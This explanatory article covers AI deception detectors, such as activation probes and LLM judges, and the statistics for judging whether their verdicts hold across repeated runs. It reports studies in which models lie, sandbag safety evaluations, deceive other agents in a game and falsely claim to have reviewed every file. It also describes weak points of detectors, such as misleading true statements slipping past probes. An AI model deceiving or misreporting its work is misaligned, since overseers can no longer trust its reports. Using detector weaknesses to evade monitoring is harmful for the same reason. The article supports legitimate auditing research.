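# Stability of AI deception detectors across repeated runs, and what auditors should do when verdicts conflict

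## What is a deception detector, and what counts as repeating its test?

A deception detector is a method for telling whether an AI model is saying something it believes to be false. The detector takes a response from the model under test (the subject model) and returns a score, which a cut-off turns into a verdict of deceptive or honest. Auditors want detectors because a model's own account of itself is weak evidence. A model that hides its aims from users would presumably hide them from an auditor too.

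Detectors come in two families. Activation-based detectors use the numbers computed inside the network while it processes text. Output-based detectors use what the model writes, or how probable one reply is compared with another. Researchers have mostly measured how often these methods are right on a fixed set of examples, which is different from measuring whether a detector gives the same verdict twice. "Running the test again" can also mean several things.

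### Lies, errors and deception

The most common definition of lying requires the speaker to believe that their statement is false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. This belief separates a lie from an error. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia because it learned that in training has made an error. If it would answer Canberra in any neutral conversation but says Sydney here, it may be lying.

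The standard philosophical definition also requires an intent to deceive, though several philosophers now reject that condition, as *Lying and Deception* reports. Much detector research drops it too. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a model as lying when it makes a false statement that it believes is false, but acknowledge that everyday usage typically requires more.

A definition of deception that leaves out intent includes falsehoods that deceive nobody and misses deception that uses only true statements. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses mainly on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A model that recites a falsehood because the user asked for one says something it believes false but deceives nobody. True statements can also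 deceive. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) describes a witness who was asked whether he had ever held Swiss bank accounts and answered that his company once had one in Zurich. The answer was true, but it hid his personal accounts. Berger then tested detectors trained to separate true from false statements. On the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, one flagged 84% of lies but only 54% of misleading truths.

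"Belief" is the least clear term here, because a language model can play a flat-earther as readily as a geographer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's belief as whatever the default helpful assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They check for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it says the Earth is flat. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether such role-play is deception at all, which is one of several reasons to doubt the labels on test data.

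### How a linear probe reaches a verdict

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer of the network. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on those lists. The standard example comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, who worked with the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, and several other teams have since rebuilt the probe, and their descriptions give the recipe:

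1. Take a plain true statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. Insert it as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. The words of the reply are identical in both cases. The usual training set has 306 such pairs, according to *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025).
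2. Record the activations at one chosen layer for each token of the reply, leaving out the last five. Without that cut, the probe could learn from whether the sentence ends in a true or a false claim. The aim is to capture the effect of the instruction.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot a + b$ tends to be high for activations $a$ recorded under the dishonest instruction and low for the others.
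4. To score a new response of $T$ tokens, compute that quantity at each token and average: $s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w \cdot a_t + b)$. The choice of which tokens enter the average is the pooling rule.
5. Choose a threshold $\tau$ and call the response deceptive when $s > \tau$. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs on ordinary chat from a public dataset called Alpaca, at the point where the probe would flag 1% of replies.

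The 1% in the last step is a false positive rate, the share of honest items that a detector flags as deceptive. It holds for ordinary chat but is not guaranteed for other kinds of text. Recall is the share of deceptive items that the detector catches.

Studies of deception detectors often report two figures, AUROC and balanced accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive item above a randomly chosen honest one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. An AUROC of 1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the detector tends to score honest items above deceptive ones (an inversion). Balanced accuracy, which does depend on the threshold, is the average of the detector's accuracy on deceptive items and its accuracy on honest ones. A detector that calls everything honest therefore gets 0.5, however rare lies are in the test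 set.

A detector's scores can be informative even when its verdicts are barely better than chance. Cooney and colleagues tried their version of the probe on models they had trained to hide a behaviour (model organisms). Its median AUROC, which measures the scores, was 0.75, and its median balanced accuracy, which measures the verdicts, was 0.52, where chance is 0.5 for both.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the original probe did very well, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on scenarios far from the training data, including one where the model conceals insider trading and another where it deliberately underperforms in a safety evaluation. However, according to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and follow-up work found that it flagged fiction and harmless role-play.

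The recall figure is less reliable than the AUROC. The original work reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all the chat replies, whereas the described method first averages each reply into one score. With the threshold corrected, recall on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, also rebuilt the probe at layer 22 of the same model. They got a recall of 86.7% and an AUROC of 0.963 on that scenario set, which they considered a match to the original. Correcting the threshold can change many verdicts without changing the AUROC, which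 depends only on how the probe ranks the responses.

Later results outside the original setting are less favourable. Natarajan and colleagues applied the default recipe to Gemma 2 9B and measured an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state. Casademunt and colleagues adapted the recipe to Qwen3 32B, a Chinese model trained to censor political topics. Even after tuning, the detector reached only 0.791 on the role-playing scenarios and 0.553 on questions about censored subjects. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes trained on narrow data fail when the writing style changes, and that training on more varied data largely fixes this.

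Von Klinski and colleagues tested the Goldowsky-Dill probe on true answers given by a plain assistant and false answers given under a persona prompt, such as a flat-earther's. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.862. When they put the true answers under the persona prompt too, without changing the wording of any answer, the AUROC fell to 0.438. Much of the original score must have come from the difference between the prompts.

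### Detectors that read the output

The simplest output-based detector is a judge, a language model that reads a transcript and rates it for deception. Some judges read only the question and the answer. Casademunt and colleagues had each censored model judge its own response, presented as another model's, and the verdicts were nearly as accurate as those of an uncensored model. A judge that reads only the question and answer depends on knowing the facts. If a model lies about something that only it could know, the answer alone may not reveal the lie.

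Other judges also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before answering. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro the reasoning and the answer, and asked it to rate its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10. They removed the system prompt so that the judge could not read an instruction to lie, and they counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie, a threshold they picked by hand. When prompts told the subject models to lie, this judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 on Qwen 3.5 27B, a reasoning model, and 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no separate reasoning. The missing chain of thought is the most likely explanation for the gap, although the two models also differ in capability.

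Another method is to keep questioning the subject model after the suspect answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) asked it 50 unrelated yes/no questions and, for each one, recorded the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the model's reply. They then trained a logistic classifier on the resulting lists of 50 numbers. A more direct method is to ask the model whether its last answer was accurate and take the reply at face value. This can fail. One of the two models that Casademunt and colleagues tested replied that its answer was inaccurate more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

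The families overlap. Cooney and colleagues' own detector works by putting the question "did you lie?" to the model and then applying a probe to the activations at the yes/no token. Which detectors an auditor can use depends largely on their access to the model. Judges need only text, the 50-question method needs word probabilities, and probes need the model's internal activations.

### Four ways to repeat a test

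If an auditor has run a detector once and wants to know whether the verdict would hold, they can try four quite different things.

| Repeat | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Prompt, saved response, detector | Only chance within the detector |
| Resampling | Prompt, subject model, detector | The response |
| Rewording | Meaning of the prompt, subject model, detector | The wording, and usually the response with it |
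| Rebuilding | Prompt, saved response | The detector: refitted, altered or replaced |

Rescoring is the narrowest kind of repeat. The subject model has already finished, so a changed verdict can only come from the detector or the software around it. A probe's calculation is fixed arithmetic, and a careful team can make it repeat exactly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes code that both fits and applies the probes, and that reproduces every reported number on a second run except the judge scores. To make this possible, the code fixes the random seed at each step that involves chance and pins the datasets to exact versions. Judges are themselves language models, so their wording and grades for the same transcript may differ each time.

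Resampling runs the subject model again. Language models normally pick each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce an honest answer on one run and a false one on another. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports drawing five reasoning traces for each scenario at temperature 1.0. A large proportion of answers that were deceptive on the first draw became honest on later ones, while honest answers seldom became deceptive. If a detector's verdict changes after resampling, both verdicts may therefore be correct. Or the model may have told the same falsehood in different words, and the detector handled the two wordings differently. Someone has to compare the responses to tell these cases apart, because the scores alone are not enough.

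Rewording a prompt changes details that ought not to matter. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Test-retest reliability concerns repeated runs of the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability concerns versions of the prompt with irrelevant details changed. If a verdict changes after rewording, the model may have behaved differently, or the detector may be sensitive to phrasing. But a new prompt normally produces a new response, so only disagreement beyond what resampling alone would have caused can be attributed to the wording. An auditor can avoid this problem by inserting the old response under the new prompt, much as von Klinski and colleagues did with their personas, but this tests the detector and reveals little about how the model would have answered.

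Rebuilding changes the detector but keeps the evidence the same. The auditor might retrain the probe with another seed, layer or dataset, move the threshold, or replace the probe with a judge. If the verdict changes, either the first verdict depended on a choice made while building the detector, or the two detectors measure different things. The change adds no information about the subject model's conduct. Such choices can go unnoticed. For example, two teams both say they follow Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, but Natarajan and colleagues train on every token of the statement except the last five, while Cooney and colleagues cut off the end of the statement and train on the last five tokens of what remains.

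The effects of rebuilding a detector can look like the effects of rewording a prompt. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt gives Llama 3.1 8B a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu wrote 14 variants of the instruction to deceive, some more forceful than others, and measured how well a probe could recover the true bit when the model was talking to a rival. Training a new probe for each variant gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, which would suggest that a change of prompt can erase or reverse the model's internal record of the truth. But a single probe, trained once on a reference prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials, so most of the apparent effect of the prompts came from the retraining.

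This happens because Jayabahu trained these probes only on conversations with allies, where the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe that follows either one looks perfect on those conversations. With a rival, the two are opposites, so a probe that follows the prescribed answer ranks the true bits backwards. On one variant, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both made no errors on held-out ally conversations.

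### Verdicts on a response and verdicts on a model

All four repeats can target either the claim that this response is a lie or the claim that this model tends to lie about a given subject or under a given kind of pressure. Detectors mostly give verdicts on the first claim. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulates a lie-detection audit in which the detector takes one query with one reply and returns one verdict. A single query cannot establish a tendency to lie, just as it cannot reveal the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, which the paper's fairness audit estimates.

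Judging a model from its responses therefore requires many responses and a rule for combining them. Casademunt and colleagues rate single responses for honesty, and also pool ten responses to each question. They count the model as lying about a fact when it contradicts the fact more often than it states it correctly.

The rule for turning responses into a verdict can determine what the verdict is. Suppose a model lies in 30% of its responses to some prompt, and the detector never errs. Two runs of one response each will disagree 42% of the time ($2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7$) because the model is inconsistent, even though the detector is accurate. If the auditor draws ten responses per run, two rules can each give nearly the same verdict every time and still contradict each other. If the auditor calls the model deceptive only when more than half of the ten responses are lies, the model will pass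 in about 95% of runs. If a single lie is enough, it will fail in about 97%.

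## How is agreement between repeated runs measured?

Suppose a detector scores the same 1,000 transcripts twice. Each run flags 50 transcripts as deceptive, and 30 transcripts are flagged in both runs. The two runs give the same verdict on 960 transcripts, or 96%. But 20 of the 50 transcripts flagged in each run, or 40%, are not flagged in the other. The detector looks much more stable when measured by overall agreement than by agreement on flagged transcripts.

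The choice of statistic depends on whether the auditor is comparing verdicts or scores, how many runs there are, and whether the prompts were repeated exactly or reworded.

### Agreement between two sets of verdicts

Two runs over the same $N$ items produce four counts. Let $a$ be the number of items that both runs flag, $b$ the number that only the first run flags, $c$ the number that only the second flags, and $d$ the number that neither flags. In the example these are 30, 20, 20 and 930.

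| Measure | Formula | Value here | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, $p_o$ | $(a+d)/N$ | 0.96 | Quick check when both verdicts are common |
| Flip rate | $(b+c)/N$ | 0.04 | Share of all verdicts that change |
| Positive agreement | $2a/(2a+b+c)$ | 0.60 | Overlap between flags, when flags are rare |
| Cohen's kappa, $\kappa$ | $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$ | 0.58 | Two runs, corrected for chance |
| Krippendorff's alpha, $\alpha$ | $1-D_o/D_e$ | 0.58 | Several runs, corrected for chance |

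Raw agreement makes any detector of rare events look more consistent than it is. If the two runs had no flags in common, they would still agree on 900 of the 1,000 transcripts, because each flags so few. The flip rate has the same weakness, since with two runs it is 1 minus the raw agreement. It is more informative when split by the first run's verdict, because 40% of the flagged transcripts flip but only 2% of the unflagged ones do.

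Kappa compares the observed agreement with $p_e$, the agreement that two unrelated runs would reach by chance if they flagged at the same rates. Here each run flags 5% and passes 95%, so $p_e = 0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.905$, or 90.5%. The observed agreement is 5.5 percentage points above that, out of a possible 9.5, which gives a kappa of 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

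Adding 9,000 plainly honest transcripts that neither run flags raises raw agreement to 99.6%, even though the detector is no better at flagging the same transcripts twice. Kappa rises only from 0.58 to 0.60.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 language-model judges with human labels on a set of paired chatbot answers. For every judge, raw agreement was at least 33 percentage points higher than kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to the set's balanced labels, but balanced labels lower chance agreement, which should narrow the gap. Some of the gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie.

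One problem with kappa is that it depends heavily on how common each verdict is. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but nearly all of those were passes, and kappa was only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that passes and fails were about equally common, keeping the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

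Kappa depends on how often the detector flags transcripts, so two kappas are comparable only if the flag rates are similar. If two runs disagree on 40 of 1,000 transcripts, kappa is 0.58 when each run flags 5% of them and 0.92 when each flags half. Many deception test sets contain far more lies than ordinary use would, so a kappa from such a set may be much higher than the one an auditor would get on ordinary traffic.

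Some statisticians reject kappa's chance correction. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, the correction unrealistically assumes that raters always guess, and kappa tends to underestimate agreement on a rare category. The guessing assumption is certainly false for a probe. But this objection makes little numerical difference when flags are rare, because as $d$ grows, kappa approaches $2a/(2a+b+c)$, the positive agreement, which contains no chance correction. This is why the example's two values, 0.58 and 0.60, are so close. If a report gives all four counts, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

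### More than two runs

With more than two runs, "flip rate" becomes ambiguous. Suppose a transcript has a 10% chance of being flagged on each run. Two runs will disagree about it 18% of the time, but ten runs will include at least one disagreement 65% of the time. A flip rate that counts any change across runs grows with the number of runs, so it is hard to interpret unless the report states that number. The average disagreement over all pairs of runs doesn't grow this way.

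Krippendorff's alpha uses pairs. If $k$ of $m$ runs flag an item, the share of pairs that disagree about it is

$$\frac{2k(m-k)}{m(m-1)}.$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is the share of pairs of runs that disagree on an item, averaged over all items. If one of three runs flags an item, for example, two of the three pairs disagree. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the share of pairs that would disagree if verdicts were drawn at random from all items and runs pooled together. If $D_o$ is 0.04 and $D_e$ is 0.095, alpha is $1 - 0.04/0.095 = 0.58$. With two runs that flag equally often, alpha and kappa are almost identical. Alpha also works for ratings on a scale, such as a judge's scores from 0 to 10, if larger differences between ratings count as larger disagreements.

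### Agreement across rewordings

For reworded prompts, Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, propose a measure called paraphrase consistency. The tester writes $k$ paraphrases of a prompt $x$, collects one answer $a_i$ to each, and calculates the share of answers that match the most common one:

$$\mathrm{PC@}k(x)=\frac{\max_a |\{i : a_i=a\}|}{k}$$

Semantic stability is the mean of PC@k over all prompts in the test set. Flouro and Chadwick recommend using at least 100 prompts, with ten paraphrases of each. They also use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, to separate the effect of the wording from that of random sampling.

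Greedy decoding can hide false answers from an audit, and it doesn't guarantee identical runs. If a model gives a false one-word answer in 30% of samples and the true one in the rest, greedy decoding will show only the true answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites work in which the computing infrastructure caused a model's accuracy to vary between runs even at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

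PC@k suits the subject model's answers better than a detector's verdicts. It doesn't correct for chance agreement, and with only two possible verdicts it can't fall below 0.5. A detector that flagged 5% of responses at random would have a semantic stability of about 0.95. Under Flouro and Chadwick's guidance, anything over 0.9 is high robustness, so this detector would qualify. For verdicts across paraphrases, alpha is the safer choice.

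A model can get a higher PC@k by repeating a wrong answer. In one example, Flouro and Chadwick asked a small model for the largest planet, using several wordings. Its answers included Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, for a PC of 0.20. A compressed version of the same model repeatedly answered that the largest planet is the sun, and its PC was 0.60.

### Agreement between scores

A verdict hides how far a score was from the threshold. To compare the scores themselves, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between items. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, distinguish two main versions for data in which some runs score systematically higher than others:

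$$\mathrm{ICC}_{\text{consistency}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}} \qquad \mathrm{ICC}_{\text{agreement}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$ is the variance between the runs' average scores. The consistency version omits it. If the runs don't differ systematically, the simpler formula $(B-W)/(B+(k-1)W)$ is enough. Here $k$ is the number of runs, and $B$ and $W$ are the mean squares between and within items from a standard analysis of variance.

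The choice of ICC version can matter a great deal for a detector with a fixed threshold. Suppose the variance between items is 1, the noise variance is 0.05, and the second run scores every item 1 point higher than the first, apart from the noise. The consistency ICC is 0.95 and the agreement ICC is 0.65. The second run ranks the items almost exactly as the first did, but it may flag many more of them. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* recommends always using the agreement version for test-retest studies. Liljequist and colleagues would report both versions if they differ, because the difference shows that scores shifted between runs.

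Like kappa, the ICC depends on the test set. Adding some blatant lies and some plainly honest replies widens the spread between items and raises the ICC, even if the detector is as noisy as before.

Agreement also depends on what changed between the runs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 model outputs for alignment three times at temperature zero. The consistency ICC for this rescoring was 0.977, and 94% of the outputs got the same score every time. If an auditor replaces the detector, the relevant measure is agreement between different judges, and alpha between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini was only 0.627.

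### Why a stable AUROC can hide unstable verdicts

If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but some honest items cross the threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes that flag harmful prompts and work in the same way as deception probes. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In every comparison where the false positive rate at least doubled or halved, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058.

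A shift in scores doesn't have to be very large to cause a rise of that size. If the scores of harmless items follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of them. If all the scores then rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags about 15%. Shire and Kim found that changes in the spread of the scores also mattered, so subtracting the average shift would not always fix the problem.

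Verdicts can also change without any overall shift, because the scores of individual items vary randomly. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) used data on 500 heart-attack patients to build a model predicting death within 30 days, then rebuilt it many times on random resamples of the same data. The AUROC stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95% of the rebuilt models. But for a patient whose original predicted risk was 0.2, the predictions ranged from about 0 to 0.8. AUROC averages over every pair of patients, so it can remain steady while the results for one patient change greatly. With data on 40,830 patients, the range for such a patient narrowed to 0.15–0.25.

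*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* defines a classification instability index, which is the share of rebuilt models whose verdict on an item differs from the original model's. This flip rate is normally highest for items close to the threshold. In the heart-attack example, with the threshold at a risk of 0.1, some patients with an original prediction of 0.2 had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold when the model was rebuilt. An auditor could calculate the same index for a probe by refitting it on resampled training data.

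The counts $b$ and $c$ help distinguish a shift in scores from random movement. If all scores have risen, nearly all flips go from honest to deceptive, so $c$ is large and $b$ is close to zero. Random movement produces flips in both directions. McNemar's test, which Kowalska and colleagues also discuss, checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. Moving the threshold may correct a shift but won't help with random movement.

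Studies of deception detectors often leave open how to measure agreement between repeated runs. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), for example, uses AUROC as its main measure and leaves the false positive rate at strict thresholds to future work. That is reasonable for a study of what a model represents internally, but an auditor who needs verdicts has to measure agreement at the threshold they will use.

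### Separating the sources of disagreement

Agreement statistics show how much the runs disagree. To find out why, the auditor has to vary several things at once and estimate how much each contributes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the simplest split, in which total variance is the variance between questions plus the average variance between answers to the same question. Rerunning a fixed set of questions, however many times, measures only the variance between answers.

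A crossed design separates more sources. The auditor takes $N$ items, writes $V$ wordings of each, samples $R$ responses to every wording, and has $M$ versions of the detector score every response. For the average score $\bar{Y}$, a simplified version of Messing's formula, adapted to detectors, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y})=\frac{\sigma^2_{I}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{W}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{D}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{IW}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{ID}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{WD}}{VM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{S}}{NVR}+\frac{\sigma^2_{E}}{NVRM}.$$

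The first three terms are the variances due to items, wordings and detector versions. The next three are interactions. A large $\sigma^2_{ID}$, for example, means that the detector versions disagree about particular items, even if they flag the same number overall. The last two terms are the variance between sampled responses and the remaining noise. A mixed-effects model fitted to the crossed data can estimate all of these.

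Testing more items reduces $\sigma^2_I/N$ but not $\sigma^2_W/V$ or $\sigma^2_D/M$. With a single wording and a single detector, testing ten times as many items can therefore produce a very narrow error bar around a result that another wording or detector would have changed. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that included these sources of variance. If the auditor's claim concerns only one detector, the error bar should leave out variance between detectors, but the report should then limit the claim to that detector.

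In Messing's safety example, most of the variance in the overall result came from the judges. Three judges rated the responses of four language models to 36 prompts. Differences between the judges' average ratings made up 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular items made up another 16.7%. The main effect of prompt wording and the contribution of repeated calls were each below 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the basic design. Using all five wordings and eight repeats gained only another 5%, at 120 times the basic cost.

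These proportions don't hold for other tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key and no judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and adding questions was the best use of the budget. Messing recommends running a small crossed pilot to find the largest source of variance before spending the main budget.

A pilot needs to run each combination of system, item and judge more than once. With a single run, random noise can't be distinguished from a real interaction between the three, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs. A pilot meant to measure the detector's reliability also has to vary the detector. In an example from *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a single judge with a single prompt had a reliability coefficient of 0.52, but an error-free judge would have got the same value because the coefficient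 mostly reflected the set of responses. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* offers a framework that assesses a judge's reliability in the same analysis that answers a study's main question, without a separate experiment.

### Why repeated runs are not independent items

Suppose an auditor runs 100 prompts ten times each and wants an error bar for the share of responses that the detector flags. The auditor should first average the ten verdicts for each prompt, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. Miller explains that the auditor should not treat the 1,000 verdicts as independent, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other.

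Miller's own illustration makes the size of the error easy to work out. Let the chance of a flag vary evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. The variance between prompts is then $1/12$, and the average variance between runs of the same prompt is $1/6$. The correct standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1/12+(1/6)/10}{100}}\approx 0.032,$$

or 3.2 percentage points. Pooling all 1,000 verdicts gives 1.6 points, half the correct value. The 1,000 verdicts are worth only as much as 250 verdicts on different prompts. More reruns bring little further improvement, since even an unlimited number would leave 2.9 points. (How many runs it takes to catch a rare lie is a separate question.)

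The correct standard error also depends on what the auditor wants to claim. A 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on all questions of that kind. If the claim covers only these 100 prompts, the variance between prompts is excluded and the standard error is 1.3 points. The pooled figure of 1.6 is therefore too large for the fixed set and far too small for prompts in general.

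Prompts may themselves come in groups, such as 20 versions of one insider-trading scenario. Miller then uses a clustered standard error, which is very nearly

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c T_c^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts. To get $T_c$, the auditor subtracts the overall average from the average score of each prompt in group $c$ and adds up the differences. If prompts in the same group tend to score high or low together, these differences build up instead of cancelling out, and the error bar widens. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one. Kowalska and colleagues warn that confidence intervals for kappa need similar care, because kappa also assumes that items are independent.

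*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few groups, and that many benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable below a few hundred items, whether or not the items are grouped. Many deception tests probably have both problems, since one scenario can supply hundreds of transcripts. If all the transcripts come from one scenario, no formula can estimate how much the result would change in another.

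For small, grouped data, recent guidance favours hierarchical models, which estimate the variation at every level together. UK AISI's free software package *HiBayES* fits Bayesian versions of these models to repetitions within items, and items within domains. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods, including resampling whole groups. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the estimates from resampling groups.

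Keller and colleagues also recommend a type of hierarchical model, though they acknowledge that it requires more assumptions than simple averages. It can distinguish between tests with the same average result. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, a set of language models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models' results were more consistent for any one question but varied more from question to question. Two deception tests with the same flag rate could differ in the same way. In one, the detector might flag the same few prompts on every run, and in the other it might flag any prompt occasionally.

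## Does a model deceive every time the same test is run?

In recent evaluations that repeated the same test, many models deceived on some runs and behaved honestly on others. A detector can therefore return opposite verdicts on two runs and be right both times.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report the scope of their review. Most of the twelve models attempted each of five tasks 20 times. Logs recorded which files an agent had opened, and a judge classified what the agent claimed. In 100 runs, Claude Opus 5 read something from every file 39 times, admitted to a gap 25 times, and falsely claimed a complete review 36 times. Some of this mix reflects differences between the five tasks. But if each task had ended the same way on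 all 20 runs, every total would be a multiple of 20. These totals are possible only if the outcome varied between runs on at least two tasks.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which four agents choose between four rooms and only one agent knows which room is harmful. Nobody tells that agent to deceive. Eight models each played the informed role 49 times. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of its runs (95% interval 2–17%), Claude Sonnet 5 in 59%, and Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 in every run. At a rate of 59%, two runs will give different results 48% of the time. The runs weren't exact repeats, because the opponents varied. The study also counts some silence as deception, so a narrower definition would give lower rates.

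Neither study separates variation in the subject model from variation in the judge. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) did so in *ASSERT*, using 120 conversations designed to elicit deception from GPT-5.5. When they judged the same transcripts five more times, the pass rate stayed between 81% and 83%. When they generated new transcripts from the same 120 briefs, it ranged from 82% to 87% over three reruns. Some of that variation may have come from the language model that played the user. A five-point spread is also no more than chance would produce with 120 conversations. Many conversations could still have changed from pass to fail if a similar number changed from fail to pass.

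### Temperature, rounding and batches

A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$. The software then picks one token at random, with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that a single token decides between a true answer and a false one, and that the false one has a 30% chance at $T=1$. At $T=0.5$ its chance is about 16%, and it approaches zero as $T$ does. A deception rate therefore depends on the temperature, which auditors of commercial models don't always know. Casey and colleagues used each provider's default settings, which their access service did not disclose.

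Studies of harmful requests give some idea of the size of the effect. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the decision to refuse or comply flipped 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled each prompt 100 times and found that unsafe responses rose only from 5.5% to 7.6% between the same two temperatures. Although the studies differ in other ways, they suggest that temperature can affect the consistency of answers more than the average rate of unsafe responses.

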